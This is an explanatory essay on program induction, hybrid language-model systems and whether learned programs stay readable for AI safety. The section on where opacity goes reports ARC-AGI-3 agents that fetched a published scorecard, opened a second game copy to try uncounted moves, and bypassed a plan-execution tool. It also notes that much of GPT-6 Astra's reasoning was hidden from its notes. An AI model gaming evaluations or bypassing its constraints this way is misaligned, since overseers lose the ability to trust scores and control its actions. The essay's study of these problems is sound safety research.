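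AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, a score of 13.33%. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, compared with $0.20 per task for the 2025 contest winner. Case and Danger describe the score as on par with the top three in that contest, but those teams were scored on private tasks. Because there were only 120 tasks, a different set of the same difficulty could easily have produced a score between 7% and 19% by chance.

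The table compares AlexNot with other small systems. All the scores come from public evaluation tasks.

| System | What it learns | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Readable programs | – | 13.3% |
| Neurosymbolic solver, 2026 | Readable programs | 3.5% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Network weights | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Network weights | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | Network weights for one puzzle | 20% | 4% |

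AlexNot beats all three networks on the harder benchmark, which is impressive for a system that doesn't learn from the training tasks the way a network does. However, its pattern-matchers have knowledge about the puzzles built in, whereas the Tiny Recursive Model and Vakde's transformer had to learn most of theirs from examples. The best small network of 2026, the 76-million-parameter model, also scored well over twice as high as AlexNot, with 35.69% on hidden tasks.

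Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC. AlexNot could get through all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, which left nearly all the allotted time for the network. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won in 2025 with 24.03%, but the two scores may come from different hidden tasks, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough estimate of what AlexNot added. Such a gain is plausible if the two systems fail on different puzzles. Case and Danger conclude that symbolic and neural methods do better together than alone.

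They also tested the approach beyond puzzles. A version called AlexNot-ODE rediscovered known differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time, from sparse and noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. The method therefore doesn't depend on coloured grids, but a differential equation is again a short formula that fits the data almost exactly. Case and Danger give a design sketch for ARC-AGI-3 but no score.

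AlexNot is the strongest recent demonstration of pure program induction, but its developers argue for hybrid systems, not for replacing deep learning. They write that they "do not think our field should return to pure-symbolic AI", and describe AlexNot as a proof of concept for giving AI systems more symbolic parts. They think this would make AI cheaper, easier to verify and less likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

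### Text, sound and images

Most of the data that AI systems deal with has no short, exact rule behind it. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran et al., 2025) measures how well models can find programs for such data. A model receives a sequence taken from real text, audio or DNA and must write the shortest program it can that outputs exactly that sequence. The model can always write a program that contains the full sequence, but to compress the data it must find regularities and express them in code.

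GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the leading models at the time, performed poorly on the test. Yoran and colleagues then trained their own models on artificial sequences that random programs generated. These models compressed new artificial sequences better than earlier methods did, but the improvement carried over poorly to real data. Each artificial sequence comes from a compact program, but there may be no such program to find for a paragraph of English or a recording of speech. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the low scores are weak evidence of what a language model could do today. The results do show that skill at finding programs for artificial sequences doesn't necessarily transfer to real data.

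A rough calculation suggests why pure program search would have even more trouble. A program that predicts English well must contain a vocabulary, and 10,000 words at only ten bits each take up 100,000 bits, before any grammar or knowledge of the world. Levin search is already impractical for a 60-bit program. A learner can avoid searching for the whole program at once by adding one word or rule at a time and keeping each addition that shortens the description of the data, as DreamCoder does with its library. But each addition requires its own search, and many regularities in language are tendencies that save only a fraction of a bit each time they apply. A network can adjust billions of weights together to capture many such tendencies, without anyone having to state them.

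No pure program inducer competes with neural networks at general language tasks or at recognising objects in photographs. Handwritten characters were the most promising case in vision, but networks overtook Bayesian Program Learning there too. In office work, Excel's tool for rearranging text from examples is a success and is available to millions of people, but it handles only one narrow kind of task. It cannot read a contract, answer a customer or decide which spreadsheet a manager meant. Programs that did such work would need to cover much of what people know about language and the world, and nobody has found a way to induce them without a neural network.

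### Would more investment close the gap?

Supporters of program induction can reply that this comparison is unfair. Companies have spent vastly more money and effort on neural networks, so the present gap may reflect past funding rather than the limits of program induction. AlexNot supports this reply to some extent, because two people with almost no computing budget matched scores that had won prizes a year earlier, at least on public tasks. Symbolic methods might have improved much faster with thousands of researchers working on them.

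The ARC-AGI contests partially test this argument, because they limit each entry's computing power but leave the choice of method open. The prize money in 2025 came to more than $725,000, and Faisal reports that 8,466 teams entered the two competitions in 2026. Many people therefore had a reason to look for a breakthrough on these puzzles using symbolic methods that need little computing power, if one was close. The contests do give neural networks one advantage, since an entrant can download a pretrained language model that a company spent millions to develop. But this does not explain the results of networks trained from scratch, such as Vakde's, whose whole training run cost 67 cents.

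Neural networks were once neglected too. In 2012 AlexNet, the network whose name AlexNot plays on, won the leading image-recognition contest running on two consumer graphics cards, with an error rate about 40% lower than the runner-up's. Investment on today's scale followed, so unequal funding can explain part of the present gap but not how it began.

Larger networks trained on more data have kept improving, whereas even a computer a billion times faster would let Levin search find programs only a few instructions longer. Money spent on program induction would therefore have to go towards better languages, better priors and better ways to guide the search. Such improvements can help far more than faster computers, as the choice of instructions in Schmidhuber's Towers of Hanoi experiment showed, and far fewer people have worked on them than on networks. An undiscovered method of this kind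 might let program induction scale. At present, though, the most effective known way to choose promising programs in a broad domain is to train a neural network to do it.

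## Neural networks that find the programs

Schmidhuber's system searched for days before it found a ten-instruction program. A language model can write a few hundred lines in minutes because it has learned from existing code which programs people tend to write. Many recent systems therefore use a language model to propose programs and an explicit check to test them. This makes program induction practical for problems far too hard to solve by enumeration, but it also brings back the kind of network that program induction was meant to replace for safety reasons.

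### How the loop works

Many of these hybrid systems learn an executable world model, which is runnable code that states how an environment changes and that anyone can test against observations. The usual loop has four steps:

1. A language model reads a record of past actions and their results, and writes a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
2. A computer runs the program on every recorded step and compares its predictions with what happened.
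3. If any prediction is wrong, the language model sees the mismatch and revises the code.
4. Once the program fits the record, a planner (an ordinary search algorithm) uses it to try out sequences of actions, and the agent carries out the best one. Surprises go into the record, and the loop starts again.

In an invented example, a player walks along a corridor. The language model's first program adds 1 to the player's position whenever someone presses "right". This fits six moves, but on the seventh the player is at position 7 and stays there. Two revisions explain what happened:

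```
Version A: "right" adds 1, unless the position is 7
Version B: "right" adds 1, unless the next cell is grey
```

Both versions reproduce all seven moves. If grey cells are walls, only version B will work on the next level, where the walls are in different places. Both versions will pass the check until the player reaches another wall, so until then the agent's beliefs depend on which version the language model happened to write.

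*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, contrasts this loop with asking the language model itself to predict each next state. Code gives the same prediction every time, and a person or a proof tool can examine it separately from the model that wrote it.

### WorldCoder

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. WorldCoder represents each state as a set of objects with positions and properties, such as a door that is open or closed. GPT-4 writes one Python function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward. When there are several versions, WorldCoder tends to revise the one that explains the largest share of the record, unless it has already revised that version many times.

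Fitting the record is not enough when the agent has never received a reward, because a program that never gives any reward would also fit. WorldCoder therefore requires the program to be optimistic, meaning it must predict that some sequence of actions leads to a reward. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key that the agent has not yet picked up. The language model might write a reward function that rewards touching the key. The planner then sends the agent to the key, which tests the guess.

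Tang and colleagues prove that an agent with such a model needs at most

D × (K + 1)

actions to reach its goal. D is the largest number of moves that separates any two states. K is the size of the largest set of independent observations, where "independent" means that for each observation, some program in the class explains all the others but not that one. The proof works because every failed prediction adds an independent observation to the record. There can be at most K failures, and each takes at most D actions to find. With D = 20 and K = 30, the agent needs at most 620 actions. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, a perfect planner, and a class of programs that contains the true rules. It also assumes that the agent always has a program that meets both requirements. Finding that program is the expensive step in Levin search, and WorldCoder leaves it to GPT-4.

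In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, WorldCoder learned a working model from its first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The comparison favors WorldCoder because it uses GPT-4, whose training data included text about Sokoban. But that knowledge was not enough by itself, since a language-model agent that reasoned about each move in words solved only 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. WorldCoder failed on levels with five or more boxes because its planner was too weak, but a better planner could use the same program.

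Learning Sokoban took about 400,000 language-model tokens and cost about $15. After that, the agent could take any number of actions without calling GPT-4 again.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

A network that can write a program for a puzzle might also be able to predict the answer directly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on ARC-AGI-1. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same artificial puzzles. One learned to write a Python program that turns each input grid into its output, and the other learned to produce the output grid itself. To create the puzzles, people wrote 100 programs by hand, later increased to 160, and other language models varied and recombined them.

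The program writer produced thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and discarded any that failed on the examples. The table gives scores on the 400 public evaluation tasks. The larger experiment also used more candidates and, for direct prediction, test-time training.

| Method | 100,000 training puzzles | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| Predict the answer | 15.3% | 39.3% |
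| Use a program if one fits, otherwise predict | 26.5% | 54.4% |

The average person scores 60.2% on these tasks. The two methods did about equally well but mostly solved different puzzles, and this held when Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points. Programs worked better for counting and for rules that combine several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

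These results show two gaps in the safety case for hybrids. In the larger experiment, about three in ten of the puzzles that the combined system solved were answered without a program, so nobody could inspect the reasoning. About 9% of the programs that fit all the examples still gave the wrong answer on the test grid. A majority vote among the fitting programs would correct about half of these errors.

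SOAR, which Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer published in 2025, also fine-tunes the language model on the programs it writes and revises while searching for solutions to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Failed programs are useful training data too, because a program that gives the wrong outputs for its intended puzzle is a correct solution to another puzzle with those outputs. SOAR solved 52% of the public evaluation tasks. DreamCoder also learned from its own programs, but it stored part of what it learned in a library that people could read, whereas SOAR stores what it learns in the network's weights.

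### Executable models for ARC-AGI-3

The full loop suits the games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) builds the loop around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex maintains a Python model of the game's rules, a renderer that draws the screen from the model's state, and a planner. One supplied tool replays every past action in the model and compares the predicted screens with the real ones. Another carries out a plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the real game differs from the model. A simple controller repeatedly prompts Codex to replace special cases with general rules, as a programmer might replace version A with version B in the corridor example.

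With GPT-5.5, this agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%. With GPT-5.4, it finished 8 and scored 41.3%. These scores did not show how much the explicit program had contributed, so Rodionov ran a second study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...?* (2026). It compares four versions of the agent:

- **Text:** Codex keeps a written description of the game. It can still write and run short scripts, but doesn't have to maintain a program.
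- **Program:** Codex must also maintain an executable model and planning code, organised however it likes.
- **Simplified:** The controller also asks Codex to simplify and generalise its code between stretches of play.
- **Verified:** Codex also receives templates and checking tools, and its model must reproduce every cell of every recorded screen, apart from animations.

The table gives the average score over the 25 public games at different settings for how long the model reasons. The last two rows use an updated version of the agent, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

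| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a stronger model or more reasoning improved every version, often by more than any change in design. Simply requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings Rodionov tested, by as much as 7.7 points. Simplification helped in every setting except GPT-5.4 at high effort, where the model may have been simplifying code before it understood the game. The verified version scored highest in every setting, though with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort it beat the text version by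 only 2.3 points. Because the verified version also came with templates and tools, the study doesn't show how much of its lead came from the checking.

At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer needed an explicit program to finish the games. The text version completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. The verified version took 7,758 actions and scored 2.8 points higher, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens, weighted by price. At the lower effort setting, the verified version still completed every level, while the text version left five unsolved.

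Each agent played each game only once, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen the public games in training because it came out after them. Even so, the results suggest a problem for the safety proposal. A developer who cares only about scores and costs may have little reason to make a strong model keep an explicit program. People who want a program they can read may have to pay extra for it, and the extra cost could grow in environments more complicated than these games.

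An agent can also pass the replay test without understanding the game. In one game, with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verified agent scored 4.8% and the text version scored 90.6%. Rodionov calls this "tunnel vision". After repeated failures, a later version of the agent therefore asks Codex what its model might be missing.

### The notes and tools of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra produced something close to explicit world models on its own. Under ARC Prize's standard condition, it filled the notes it carried forward with a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans. The note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed a sequence of changes to two mechanisms, which Astra identified by their colour numbers. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. The shorthand, which ARC Prize describes as improvised algebra,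 falls short of a full programming language.

In a separate test, Astra could also run code, and it wrote new tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another that predicted the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed. WorldCoder and Rodionov's agent use the same loop, but Astra assembled it itself.

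A person could learn a good deal about Astra's plans from these notes, but they were not a full record of its reasoning. With notes alone, Astra scored 54.8% at high effort. It scored 99.9% at the same effort with the provider adapter, which also preserves hidden reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. The adapter also condenses long histories, so the gap doesn't exactly measure what the notes left out, but it suggests that much of what Astra used to win was hidden from readers.

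### From source code to control programs

Sometimes an environment's rules already exist as code, and the remaining task is to decide what to do. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra read the source code of games and simulators and write programs to control the players or robots in them. This is program synthesis from a specification, since the rules are given, although Astra could also revise its programs after watching them play. The finished programs run without Astra and receive the same observations as the networks they compete with.

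Astra's programs beat standard reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 tasks, which ranged from StarCraft battles to landing a spacecraft. They also needed far less practice. In a small maze where the player must find a key and open a door, Astra reached the target success rate after 1,789 steps of experience, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a method that learns a neural world model. DreamerV3 was better at making a two-legged robot walk.

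The programs contain rules that a person can follow. In one StarCraft battle, a long-range unit retreats if the nearest short-range enemy comes within a distance of 2.8. For a few steps after the unit fires, the limit rises to 5.7. Each short-range unit chooses its target using a weighted sum of each enemy's distance, health and shields, so these units tend to attack the same enemy without communicating. These rules won every test battle, while the reinforcement learner won 6%. A reader can see what the rules do but can't tell from the code why the limit is 2.8 rather than 3.5.

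Zhang and colleagues also tested Astra without the source code. It did better with the code on eight of the 16 tasks, worse on three and equally well on five, and most of the differences were small. Much of its advantage over reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from what it already knew and how well it could reason about a task. The source code mattered more when Astra had to learn from a fixed set of recordings that contained few successes. In one simulated kitchen, its programs completed all four chores in 92% of attempts when Astra had the code and 3% when it didn't.

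Explicit control programs did worse when the task required precise movement. Using only recorded data, they averaged 59.9 points on simulated running and hopping, while the best learning method averaged 80.6. On tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for a network that simply imitated the recordings. For one of the running robots, Astra's program relied on a statistical model fitted to ten recorded runs, so although it was Python code, it consisted mainly of a table of fitted numbers.

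*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) reports a similar limit for world models. The system first runs short experiments to choose the general form of the physics from a small set supplied for each environment. For example, it tests whether a block keeps sliding after a robot stops pushing it. It then fits the unknown constants so that predictions stay accurate over many steps. Planning with the resulting programs succeeded in 69% of tests on average, 23.5 percentage points more than with the best earlier method that wrote world models as code. The success rate was higher than with a neural world model when a robot had to grasp and move a cube (86% against 74%), but much lower when it had to push a block into place (22% against 96%). Pushing depends on exactly where and at what angle two surfaces meet, which a short formula captures poorly.

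### Turning a trained network into code

One can also train a network first and then extract a program from it. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that automates this for small networks. MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a set of numbers, called the hidden state, as memory.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that computes the same function, which makes the resulting program much easier to read. For a task that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced a correct program full of arbitrary constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, the program stored five numbers and added them up.

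Next, MIPS looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden state. If the state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS concludes that the network is storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. MIPS then searched for the simplest formulas that describe how these bits change, and found a rule equivalent to this:

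```
digit = 1 if an odd number of (x, y, carry) are 1, otherwise 0
carry = 1 if at least two of (x, y, carry) are 1, otherwise 0
```

Here x and y are the next digits of the two numbers, and both lines use the old value of the carry. The network had found this standard method of binary addition from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to show that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing on the original network could have established.

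MIPS solved 32 of 62 simple tasks that a recurrent network had already learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in early 2024, could not solve 13 of those 32 by writing code from examples. MIPS failed when the network's hidden states were too noisy to sort into exact values, or when the network stored information in continuous quantities.

The method faces serious obstacles on larger networks. The largest hidden state that any of the 62 tasks required had 81 numbers, while language models have billions of weights and handle information that doesn't come in whole numbers. MIPS also tries every possible assignment of clusters to bits, and the number of assignments grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 20 trillion for four. Michaud and colleagues call their work "a modest first attempt" and leave larger networks and other designs to future research. Nobody has yet turned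 a large language model into a readable program in this way.

If someone extracted a program from a network, the safety argument would be stronger than it is for code that a language model writes. The extracted program can replace the network, and people can compare the two on as many inputs as they like. A program that a language model writes doesn't replace any part of the model, which remains as opaque as before.

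### Where the opacity goes

In a hybrid, the opaque network decides which programs the checker sees. Let q(p) be the probability that the network proposes program p, and suppose that the system keeps asking for programs until one passes every check. The probability that it ends up with p is then

q(p) / (the sum of q over all programs that pass).

This is the rule for updating a prior when the data eliminate some hypotheses and leave the others, so q serves as the learner's prior. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025), which learns models of partly observable environments, describes its language model as a prior over programs. As in Domke's method, this prior is hidden in the network's weights.

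Suppose two programs pass every check. One is right, and the other contains an extra rule for a situation that has not yet occurred. If the network writes the right one once in 100 attempts and the flawed one once in 1,000, the system will choose the flawed program 9% of the time. If something in the network's training made it ten times as likely to write the flawed program as the right one, the system would choose the flawed one 91% of the time, and the test results would look the same as before.

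People can reduce this dependence by collecting many programs that pass and choosing among them by an explicit rule, such as description length. They can also look for a situation where the programs disagree and run an experiment there. But neither method can select a program that the network never writes. The main remaining advantage over an ordinary network is that someone reading the flawed program may notice the extra rule.

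How much that protects people depends on what the network does after it has written the program. Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two designs from Google DeepMind. In one, the language model writes a full simulator of a game, and a planner then chooses the moves. In the other, AutoHarness, the language model still chooses the moves and writes only enough code to stop itself from making invalid ones. The table sorts this section's main systems by this difference.

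| System | What the network does once the program exists | What people can check in the code |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Nothing, unless a new goal needs a new reward function | The rules, the rewards and the planner |
| Zhang and colleagues' control programs | Nothing, unless someone asks for a revision | How the program chooses every action |
| MIPS | Nothing | The whole computation |
| Li and colleagues' combined system | Predicts the answer if no program fits | The answers that come from programs |
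| Rodionov's verified agent | Chooses actions and keeps rewriting the program | The agent's current model of the game |
| AutoHarness | Chooses the moves | Which moves the code allows |

Once the network is no longer involved, reviewers have a fixed program that they can study for as long as they need. Segerie and Gédéon want this arrangement for whole AI systems, but it lasts only as long as the program keeps working. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the area that a maze player could see from 7 × 7 cells to 5 × 5, the success rate of Astra's program for the key-and-door maze fell from 100% to zero. Astra repaired the program in a single revision without any practice. In one of the StarCraft battles, a similar change cut the win rate from 85% to 4%, and Astra's revision reduced it further, to under 2%. Every revision involves the network again and requires a new review, so reviewers would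 have little time to benefit from a fixed program in an environment that changes often.

If the network stays in charge, it can also act in ways that the program does not describe. Rodionov found examples in earlier versions of the ARC-AGI-3 test, which he discarded. One agent appears to have identified the game it was playing and downloaded a published scorecard or related material. Another seems to have opened a second copy of a game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Checking the agents' world models would not have revealed either action, because neither involved a wrong prediction about the game. Agents with fewer constraints were more likely to do this. Rodionov solved the problem with ordinary security measures, such as cutting off internet access and blocking second copies.

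A stricter design could remove the network's direct access to the environment and let it act only through a tool that carries out plans from the checked model. Rodionov's first agent had such a tool but could bypass it. In the second study, Codex was responsible for running the checks itself. Enforcing the restriction would ensure that every action followed from a program people could read. But an agent that is still learning also has to try actions whose results its program cannot yet predict, and the designers would need some other safeguard for those.

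## Whether learned programs stay readable

Reading a learned program can help people catch a bad rule only if the program stays readable once it contains most of what the system knows. The readable programs described so far are small. DreamCoder's sorting program makes five function calls, and the rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a StarCraft unit fit in a paragraph. A program with broad knowledge of the world would be far longer, and several writers on AI safety doubt that anyone could follow it.

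### Wyeth's argument

Wyeth suspects that even a short algorithm for intelligence would come to look like noise. If so, people could infer little about the finished system from the elegance of the original code. Wyeth bases this suspicion on experience with neural networks, a theorem about prediction, a theorem about speed and a fact about compression, and calls the argument "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

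Neural networks are trained by a short procedure, yet even specialists struggle to understand the result. Wyeth recalls a talk in which Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, described large networks as "cursed". Simple learners can therefore become opaque, but it is harder to say whether all of them must, because no other kind has yet absorbed as much knowledge as networks have.

### Legg's theorem

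The theorem about prediction comes from the 2006 paper in which Legg asks whether an elegant universal predictor could exist. A predictor here is a program p that reads the bits seen so far and always outputs a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. K is again Kolmogorov complexity, here of endless sequences and of predictors. Legg proves that

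if p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, then K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. In other words, a predictor that can learn everything up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof adds program lengths to Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors. Both use the sequence made of the opposites of predictor p's guesses, which p gets wrong at every step. A program for this sequence needs only p and a few fixed instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n, so K(p) + c > n.

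Wyeth applies the theorem to transformers. People mostly care about how well a language model learns from the text in its prompt, and by that stage the model is an enormous trained network rather than a short training algorithm. The theorem is consistent with this account, but it supports the claim about noise less strongly than it may seem to.

One reason is that complexity in this sense measures length, not disorder. Legg describes a predictor that is nearly as short as the theorem allows:

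1. Store a number h, which is how many programs of at most n bits go on printing forever.
2. Run all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed one bit more than the data seen so far.
3. Find the first of these whose output matches the data, and predict its next bit.

Almost all of this predictor's complexity lies in h, a single number about n bits long. No general method can calculate h, but anyone can read the three steps and understand what h means.

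The theorem is also about sequences that are extraordinarily hard to compute. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for the nth bit, once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and predicts the next bit from the first output that matches the bits so far. A sequence can therefore require a complex predictor only if every program for it keeps exceeding the 2^n limit, which is already about 10^30 steps at the hundredth bit. Text, images and weather records are probably not that hard to compute.

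This short predictor is useless in practice, since it would take more than 10^60 steps to predict the bit after the hundredth. Legg points out that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time, because flipping a guess takes almost no time. A predictor that is both short and fast must therefore fail on some sequence generated by a program that is nearly as short and fast. This version comes closer to supporting Wyeth, as it gives a reason why a fast, general learner would need a lot of stored knowledge. But the sequence that defeats a predictor is designed to do so, and the theorem does not show that the real world contains anything similar.

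Legg also proves a limit on how well such systems can be analysed. In any consistent formal system, once n passes some threshold, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of this kind, then print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the first theorem. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine, and concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become experimental. The result does not rule out proofs that a given program never takes a certain action.

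### Speed and compression

Manuel Blum's 1967 speedup theorem shows that some computable functions have no fastest program. For any chosen speedup, there is a function for which every program has another that is faster by that much on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, so the improvements never end. A commenter on Wyeth's essay sketches how this can happen, with each faster program replacing more of a long computation with a table of stored answers. Wyeth infers that there may be no best algorithm for intelligence, only an endless series of increasingly complicated improvements.

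Blum's speedup theorem is the weakest of the four supporting arguments. Blum constructed its functions to have no fastest program, and nobody has shown that prediction or planning behaves the same way. The speedups may also appear only on inputs too large to matter. Hutter's algorithm for well-defined problems avoids the theorem by considering only programs with proofs of correctness and running-time bounds.

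A file compressed as far as possible looks like random bits, because any remaining pattern would allow a shorter version. The same applies to the shortest program that produces some data, which is what a learner based on minimum description length would ideally find.

However, a program that looks like noise in one form may be readable in another. Anyone can compress a well-written program into a file that looks random and then restore it exactly. Readable code is full of redundancy, such as descriptive names, comments and standard layout. A learner rewarded only for brevity may strip this redundancy out and reuse fragments for unrelated purposes because they happen to fit. Designers can instead reward familiar-looking code, as Librarian does by counting it as short, but they then need a way to measure what readers find familiar.

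### Where the knowledge goes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion to Wyeth's without theorems. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes asks where an AI system would store the fact that tires are usually black. If programmers wrote such facts into the source code, it would become horrifically complicated, because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the source code would have to define a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but the learning algorithm that produced GPT-3 was also simple and legible.

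This argument is harder to dismiss than the mathematical ones because it doesn't rely on artificial sequences or functions. A competent system has to know about tires, including muddy ones and toy ones, and store that knowledge somewhere. But the argument shows only that the program will be long. Suppose it devotes 100 lines to each of the 20,000 words that an adult knows. At ten seconds a line, one person could read all two million lines in about three years of full-time work, and a large team could do it in weeks. Reading GPT-3's weights at one per second would take 5,500 years, and the reader would learn nothing. Real knowledge would surely need more than 100 lines per word, but whether a person can understand each line matters more than how many lines there are.

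John Wentworth, who studies how minds and machines form concepts, doubts that learned programs would stay readable. His *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) uses a textbook diagram of cause and effect in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which wets the pavement and makes it slippery. The labels make the diagram seem easy to understand, but its mathematics doesn't use them. With different labels, the same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which affects work the next day. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would behave the same, but nobody could tell what it described.

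Wentworth argues that interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, which is just as hard for a node in a diagram as for a neuron in a network. A label may even do harm, because someone who sees a node marked "tree" may assume without checking that it tracks trees. Wentworth suggests people may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, since at least nobody imagines they understand it.

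Familiar statistical models can also be hard to interpret. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) points out that a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, can give a negative weight to a feature that should count in favour. This happens when features overlap, because each weight then depends on which other features are in the model. With thousands of overlapping features, a linear model may be no easier to interpret than a deep network, despite its simple form.

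In a reply to Wentworth, Byrnes agrees with the point but objects to the title. A probabilistic program that needs five unlabelled numbers is plainly easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000 for the same problem. But if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The examples that make explicit models look readable are all small, while a model of the whole world might be too large to interpret.

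The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) defends large matrices in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, arguing that general intelligence may require huge numbers of simple connected units, because every intelligent animal has them and decades of work on other designs have failed. Among systems of this kind, neural networks on digital computers are unusually easy to study. Researchers can copy them, stop them at any step and read every weight exactly, none of which they can do with a brain. 1a3orn also expects any model that predicts text as well as a transformer to be hard to interpret at first, whatever its form, because it has to represent nearly everything that people write about.

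The comparison with brains is fair, but it covers only existing kinds of intelligence, so it doesn't rule out a more readable kind. The prediction about text is a more serious objection to program induction, but nobody can test it yet because no learner of explicit programs has come close to a transformer at predicting text.

### What structure gives a reader

Defenders of explicit programs can accept that a capable program would be enormous and still expect it to be easier to study than a neural network, because even a billion unlabelled concepts are easier to work with if they all have the same known format. In a Bayesian network, for example, a reader who finds an unlabelled node knows that it stands for something uncertain, that the arrows into it show what it depends on directly, and that a standard algorithm updates its probability. If researchers discovered that a neural network was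 doing Bayesian inference over a huge diagram, they would regard it as a breakthrough, even if they couldn't yet interpret the diagram. Researchers who build such a diagram directly have this knowledge from the start.

How much this helps depends on the language, because a reader can learn a lot from a format only if it limits what the learner can express. Context trees have a very strict format, in which each number counts how often a bit followed a certain pattern, but they can't express a concept like "ghost". Python can express any concept, and a Python program can even contain a neural network, so knowing only that something is a Python function reveals little about what it does.

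A reviewer may also not need to read the whole program. Programmers already use tools that trace an output back to the lines that affected it, so if a decision depends on 200 lines out of two million, a reviewer can check those 200. This works well when most parts of the program are independent, but badly when thousands of factors each affect the decision slightly, as they may when a system judges whether an email is sincere. It is also less useful for finding a hidden rule that has not yet affected any decision, because tracing past decisions would not lead to it.

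Existing software suggests that large programs can still be readable. Game engines, the programs that render animated films, and epidemic simulators are all detailed models of part of the world. They are too large for one person to know in full, but teams can understand and modify them because the code has names, types and separate modules. However, people wrote these programs for others to read, and a learning algorithm isn't optimized for readability unless its designers reward it.

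Types and modules can stay more reliable than names when programs are generated automatically. A computer can check that a function takes a list of numbers and that one module does not touch another's data, but it cannot check that a function called "distance to nearest person" accounts for every person. In LILO, a language model supplies the names, so Wentworth's worry about labels that look right but are wrong applies here too.

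A small example shows both how labels matter and how definitions can replace them. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, use a logic program like this one:

```
p(X, Y)   if  p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y)  if  X is the father of Y
p1(X, Y)  if  X is the mother of Y
```

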